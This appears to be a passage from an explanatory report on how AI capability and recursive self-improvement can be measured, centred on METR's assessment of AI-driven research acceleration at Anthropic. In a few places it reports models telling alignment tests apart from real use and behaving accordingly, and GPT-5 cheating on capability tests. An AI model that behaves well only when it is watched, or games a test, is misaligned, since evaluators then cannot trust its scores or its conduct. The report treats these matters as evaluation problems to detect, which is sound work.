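METR had the same difficulty with judgement in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on models from a year earlier, which were clearly below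 it.

OpenAI measures the skills that AI research requires with its own "RSI Index", which covers finding faults in research systems, speeding up kernels, improving training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and helping to improve another model. Huxiu reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent in July 2026, compared with 41.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not publish the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them. The 16-point rise is therefore evidence of progress on the index's tasks, but 57.9 per cent is not a pass rate. Nor does it measure how close OpenAI is to recursive self-improvement, because nothing in the index tests for recursive gain. Without the tasks, outsiders also cannot find out what an expert would score.

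### Tests without an answer key

Examiners can sometimes find mistakes without knowing any right answers. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the football World Cup, they should give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage. If they give it 40 per cent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Fluri and colleagues called this a consistency check and tried it on several systems in 2023.

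Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that already played far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In a position with no pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25. In one ordinary game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move. After the researchers played that move, Leela put the chance at zero. Even a beginner could see that one of these estimates was badly wrong.

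Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, and a program that looked for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling. Language models made similar mistakes. GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse from one year to the next, and GPT-3.5 was sometimes more willing to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. Both models are long out of date, but the method works for any model.

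Consistency checks can find a system's faults, but they are a poor measure of its ability. Leela failed some of them and was still superhuman, while a program that rates every position 0 would pass them all. In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues made the checks more informative by measuring how much money someone could make from a forecaster's contradictions. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning, someone could sell it a ticket on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The seller would take in $1.20 and pay out at most $1, because at most one candidate can win. Models that lost less in this way also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The measure therefore gives examiners an indication of accuracy before the outcomes are known, though training a model to be consistent could weaken the connection.

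Events eventually settle forecasting questions, and nobody can leak the answers in advance. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Examiners can compare a model with the best human forecasters on the same questions on the same day, even if they can't forecast anything themselves.

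However, small differences in accuracy are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose that the right forecast for every question is 50 per cent and that a model always gives it, while the experts are always ten percentage points off. The model's expected Brier score is 0.25 and theirs is 0.26. It would take about 400 unrelated questions to distinguish this difference from chance, and about 1,600 if the experts were only five points off. A year might be long enough to collect that many results for forecasts a week ahead, but forecasts a decade ahead would take far too long to check.

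Experiments can provide the answer key more quickly. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Contestants receive only the sequence of building blocks and must predict the shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a typical error of about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), compared with nearly 3 for the next best entry. Like a machine-checked proof, the measurements let the organisers check answers they did not need to be able to find themselves. But when predictions are this accurate, some of the remaining disagreement may come from errors in the measurements.

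### A score over every possible task

Every test so far depends on someone's choice of tasks. In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that avoids the choice by including every task a computer could set. An agent acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards, which the definition limits to a total of at most 1. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

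Here *π* is the agent, *V*(*π*, *μ*) is its expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum includes all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with a complexity of 20 bits.

The definition doesn't refer to people, so it has no ceiling at the human level, but nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Finding *K* for an environment requires showing that no program shorter than *K* produces it. Because of the halting problem, no general method can tell which of the shorter programs still running will never finish. There are also infinitely many environments, and an agent may have to act in each of them forever. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure with an ordinary test, which ran agents on a random sample of short programs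 for a limited time.

The choice of programming language also affects how much each task counts. Suppose there are two environments, and one language describes the first in 3 bits and the second in 6, giving them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.7 and 1. A's score is 0.9/8 + 0.1/64, or 0.114, and B's is 0.103. In a language that describes the first in 6 bits and the second in 3, A scores 0.027 and B scores 0.136, so the ranking reverses. Differences between languages matter little for the complexity of very long strings, but this score gives most of its weight to environments with short descriptions.

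Unlike Sunehag's grasp, the measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that needs a billion years to choose each move can outrank one that plays almost as well in a second. The definition is still useful as a precise statement of what general ability might mean.

### Do high scores carry over to real work?

A language model's training text may include the questions and answers of published tests, so the model can recall an answer that it could not have worked out. About 15 per cent of METR's earlier suite was public. Leaving those tasks out usually made little difference, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 per cent, from about 12 hours to about 7. METR traced the drop to high scores on one public set of tasks. Those scores could reflect contamination or a real strength at that kind of task.

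Sherburn keeps the TasteVal tasks secret for this reason. Secrecy has a cost too, because other researchers can't check whether the tasks are fair.

A developer can also train a model on new tasks that closely resemble those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, mostly cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, and that developers were already training models for such work. One or two extra successes in that range would noticeably raise a model's horizon. The model would have gained real skill, but its horizon would overstate how well it does on tasks its developer had not focused on.

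Mistakes in an answer key can make a very good system look worse than it is. Understanding AI reports that about 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, contain errors, so no one can score much above 93 per cent without cheating. A model that had memorised the key would beat one that knew every subject perfectly. Once a system knows more than its examiners, someone has to investigate each disagreement with the key before marking the system's answer wrong.

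Some models also notice that they are being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit and colleagues had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. In capability tests, cheating is the more immediate problem. METR found many cases when it tested GPT-5, and now has people review suspicious runs before it reports a score.

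An agent may pass tests without cheating and still produce work that people would not accept. In March 2026 METR asked maintainers of software projects to review code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code, although all of it had passed the automatic tests. On that basis, an agent that scores 80 per cent would produce acceptable code about 40 per cent of the time. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer normally would, so this figure probably understates how useful they could be with feedback.

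The gap looks even larger in data from inside the laboratories. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google had measured on their employees' tasks. At 80 per cent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model available at the start of September, the projection was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

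These figures are strong evidence that benchmark horizons do not carry over directly to everyday research, but weaker evidence about how models compare with people. Employees may give a model tasks that are vague or impossible, and if a fifth of the tasks at every length are impossible, even a perfect model can't complete more than 80 per cent of them. A colleague given the same instructions would fail the impossible tasks too. Having people attempt a random sample of the tasks, with the same information and deadline, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

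## How could observers tell that self-improvement has begun?

If recursive self-improvement has effects outside a test, they should appear early in laboratories that use AI for their own research. Observers would need evidence that progress has sped up, that AI is the cause, and that with each new model, the next comparable improvement takes less work.

An outsider who only counts a laboratory's improvements cannot tell whether recursive gain has begun, because the rate can double for other reasons. Suppose a laboratory used to find a 5 per cent improvement to its training code every month, using 1,000 hours of computation, and now finds one every two weeks. It may have bought twice as many chips. Or it may have the same chips but use models that write code overnight, so that the chips no longer sit idle half the time. AI would then have caused the speed-up, but each improvement would still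 take 1,000 hours of computation. With recursive gain, each improvement would also take less computation, perhaps 600 hours.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR conducted the most detailed outside study of such a laboratory at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

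METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR described this as about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, in a passage quoted in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

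The interval understates the uncertainty. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Low earlier scores would exaggerate the acceleration. For example, if the index put Anthropic's October 2025 model four points too low, true gains of 10 points a year over the previous two years and 14 in the last year would look like gains of 8 a year and then 18.

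Someone who looked only at released models could also argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz points out that this is hard to maintain given the scores of unreleased models, and that recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It matters whether the change was a jump or a lasting change of pace, because one good idea can cause a jump, while a lasting change needs a continuing cause.

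Progress has sped up before, apparently for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, based on a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not focused their training on that kind of work. Anthropic's doubled pace could be uneven in the same way, since it was measured on tasks that a program or a model can grade.

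### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, an 80 per cent share means AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

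Training compute is only part of a laboratory's compute, so ruling it out as the cause of the acceleration does not rule out an increase in compute for experiments. Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If better models made experiments more worthwhile, and Anthropic bought more compute to run them, AI contributed to the whole acceleration. But part of the acceleration would disappear if Anthropic stopped buying more compute, so that part would not be self-sustaining.

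METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training at Anthropic. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions might come soon.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubled pace implies researchers have sped up roughly tenfold. She reaches that figure in three steps.

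1. **Algorithms must improve more than twice as fast.** Capability also grows with training compute, which has kept to its old rate of growth. If algorithms and training compute each used to supply half the growth, algorithms must now improve three times as fast, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration by using a range of two to three times.
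2. **Labour must speed up more than algorithms do.** Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments together. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute. If only labour speeds up, it must do so by the square of the gain in algorithms, which means four to nine times.
3. **The speed-up must keep growing.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, researchers need a larger speed-up just to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten, while accepting that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

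The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts with a case where the pace doubled and AI caused all of the increase, then changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the third step.

| Change in the assumptions | Algorithms improve | Labour must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 times as fast | 9.0 times |
| The overall pace is 1.4 times the old one | 1.8 times as fast | 3.2 times |
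| AI caused half the acceleration | 2.0 times as fast | 4.0 times |
| Algorithms supplied 58 per cent of past growth | 2.7 times as fast | 7.4 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 3.0 times as fast | 7.4 times |
| Experimental compute grew in step with the labour speed-up | 3.0 times as fast | 3.0 times |

The allowance for discoveries getting harder may be too small. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort had to triple every year to sustain the old pace. After six months of algorithms improving twice as fast, a laboratory is six months ahead of its old schedule and needs about 1.7 times as much research effort as it otherwise would. If all the extra effort comes from labour, which has a weight of only one half, the required speed-up in labour triples from 4 times to 12. If algorithms improve three times as fast for six months, the laboratory is a year ahead,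 and the required speed-up in labour rises from 9 times to 81.

A speed-up of 81 times is very hard to believe, so at least one assumption must be wrong at the upper end of the range. The one most likely to be wrong is probably that experimental compute kept growing at its old rate, because a company with much faster researchers has every reason to buy more compute for their experiments. If compute grew faster, a smaller speed-up would be enough.

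Cotra finds some support in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now make them about 12 times faster. Cotra defines a tenfold speed-up as researchers being able to do everything ten times faster, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would have to coordinate.

This is a demanding standard, and staff may mean something weaker when they give a number. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described a similar standard for an earlier claim of a fourfold speed-up. If the claim were true, Anthropic should be indifferent between having its AI systems and having technical employees who, without those systems, do four hours of equally good work in every hour. The post described this as very unlikely at the time.

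### Why code volume misleads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

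The two figures are hard to reconcile. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude wrote 80 per cent, the other 160 lines would still exceed the engineer's entire former output. Many of those 160 lines were probably not handwritten. Anthropic notes that the remainder includes automatically generated code, and that it cannot trace all of Claude's contributions.

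More code can still mean more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone speed up research by a factor of more than two. Suppose coding has a weight of one third in research output and everything else two thirds. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. The argument assumes that lines of code are as useful and concise as before. If half of the new code were padding, the same calculation would give a factor of only 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

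Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years, because it would hardly have given an engineer four years to make them. Anthropic also found that human code review had become a bottleneck, so writing code faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

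Surveys can be used to try to measure value directly, but their results depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate of the increase in their speed was 3 times, but they put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. A person may finish a task three times as fast and then spend the time saved on something less important.

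In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was very low.

Anthropic's tests of research judgement are more informative than its code counts, though they need careful reading. The company found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Claude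 Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

The improvement between models is good evidence of better judgement, because both models faced the same moments. Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64 per cent is not evidence that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time.

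### What outsiders can count

Outsiders without access to a laboratory can look for faster discovery in public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. In a note that April, METR had used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and classified the contributions as coming from people or agents.

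Records of discoveries cover real results, but publication dates can be misleading. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October would look like a burst of discovery on one day, regardless of when its models found the results. The number of recorded software flaws can also rise because more people are looking for them. The number of discoveries per researcher or per dollar would be more useful, but public records rarely include how many people searched or how much they spent.

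The speedrun avoids some of these problems because everyone works towards the same measurable target. But agents might find improvements that people would have found later. Suppose people made 20 improvements in one year, then people and agents each made 15 the next year. Agents made half of the second year's improvements, but the total rose by only 50 per cent, and some of that rise might come from new entrants or larger budgets. The speedrun also covers only one small model, while some of the most important algorithms have helped mainly at larger scales.

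Observers could look for recursion by tracking how much computation an agent used to find each improvement. If newer agents used less for comparable gains, even as easy improvements ran out, that would be direct evidence that agents were getting better at research. It would still not show that a faster training method for a small model had helped to produce the next agent.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

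METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential information could accelerate other AI developers. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, they also covered METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

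Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since details of a successful training method could help its competitors. But they prevent the public from checking the most important judgements. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its opinion more than would be ideal. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so full publication might not settle the matter.

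METR disclosed two possible pressures on its judgement. Criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

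The strongest reason to want more disclosure is that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up of its research from AI at a substantial amount, though less than double. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

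This small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company is supposed to recognise "dramatically accelerated progress" when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two, so the public figures do not show whether the threshold has been met.

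METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence, which would let people outside Anthropic and METR examine it, possibly without giving it to rival laboratories.

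### Why forecasters disagree

METR's assessment changed some forecasts sharply. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress a great deal. They gave AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was the estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory.

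Others expect a much longer wait. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But a loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration could also double the pace of progress. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a reproduction number of two thirds would eventually make algorithms improve three times as fast. That would double the overall pace if algorithms and training compute each initially supplied half of the growth. The pace would then stay at that level, provided that outside inputs kept growing steadily.

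Cotra's simple model also implies that the next doubling would be harder. To go from twice the old pace to four times, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they originally did. Labour would have to become 49 times as fast, instead of 9 times, even if discoveries got no harder. AI might provide that speed-up quickly. In March, Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold increase in output, and staff now report about a twelvefold increase. But these estimates are informal and compare different things, so they are too weak to establish a trend.

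*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy research centre CSET, warns that new data may not resolve disagreements about self-improvement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If the pace of research doubles, someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck can expect it to level off, while someone who thinks better researchers need fewer experiments can expect it to keep rising. Observers can make progress only by measuring quantities for which these views imply different results.

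### Measurements that could settle it

METR (2026) pointed out in July that laboratories could release more data relevant to recursive self-improvement. The most useful measurements would track the work and outside inputs needed for each improvement, as well as the overall pace.

| Measurement | Ordinary acceleration | Recursion | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that successive models need for comparable improvements | Stays the same or rises | Keeps falling | Laboratories, or outside testers for released models |
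| Spending on researchers, experiments and AI research agents | Keeps growing to sustain the faster pace | Can stay level while progress speeds up | Laboratories |
| Results from similar research projects assigned at random to newer or older models | Newer models add little | Newer models repeatedly reduce the work needed | Laboratories |
| Dates and scores of unreleased models | One jump, or a new steady pace | Progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs stop growing | Laboratories or METR |
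| Improvements in a public contest, with the computation each one took | More improvements for more computation | Less computation for comparable improvements | Contest organisers |

Only the first measurement tests for recursive gain directly. A laboratory could run a swap test, in which an older and a newer model each try to improve the same training code on the same budget. To find out whether the gain continues, the laboratory would use the improvements to train the next model and repeat the test. The budget must include failed attempts and any help from researchers.

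Anthropic already runs something close to the first half of this test. It gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic warns that these figures do not translate into speed-ups of real training runs. To use the test as evidence of recursive gain, the company would also have to publish how much computation each model used and check whether the model's improvements helped to produce a better improver.

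Random assignment would give a better estimate of AI's effect than asking staff how much faster they feel. A laboratory could assign some projects to its newest model and similar ones to a model from six months earlier, then compare what they achieved with the same experimental compute. The projects with the older model would lose some progress, and people might carry ideas from one group to the other. But even a small trial could show whether a claimed tenfold speed-up was roughly right.

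A laboratory could publish most of these results without revealing how it trains its models. For example, it could publish an index that sets the work needed for a standard improvement at 100 in October 2025, and let METR check the underlying data. It could also report how much each part of its research budget has grown instead of the amounts. Kaplan's December figures on training compute show that Anthropic is willing to release some information of this kind.

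Outside researchers could run swap tests on successive released models without waiting for the laboratories, and publish every attempt. This would be expensive and would miss the strongest internal models, but anyone could check the results.
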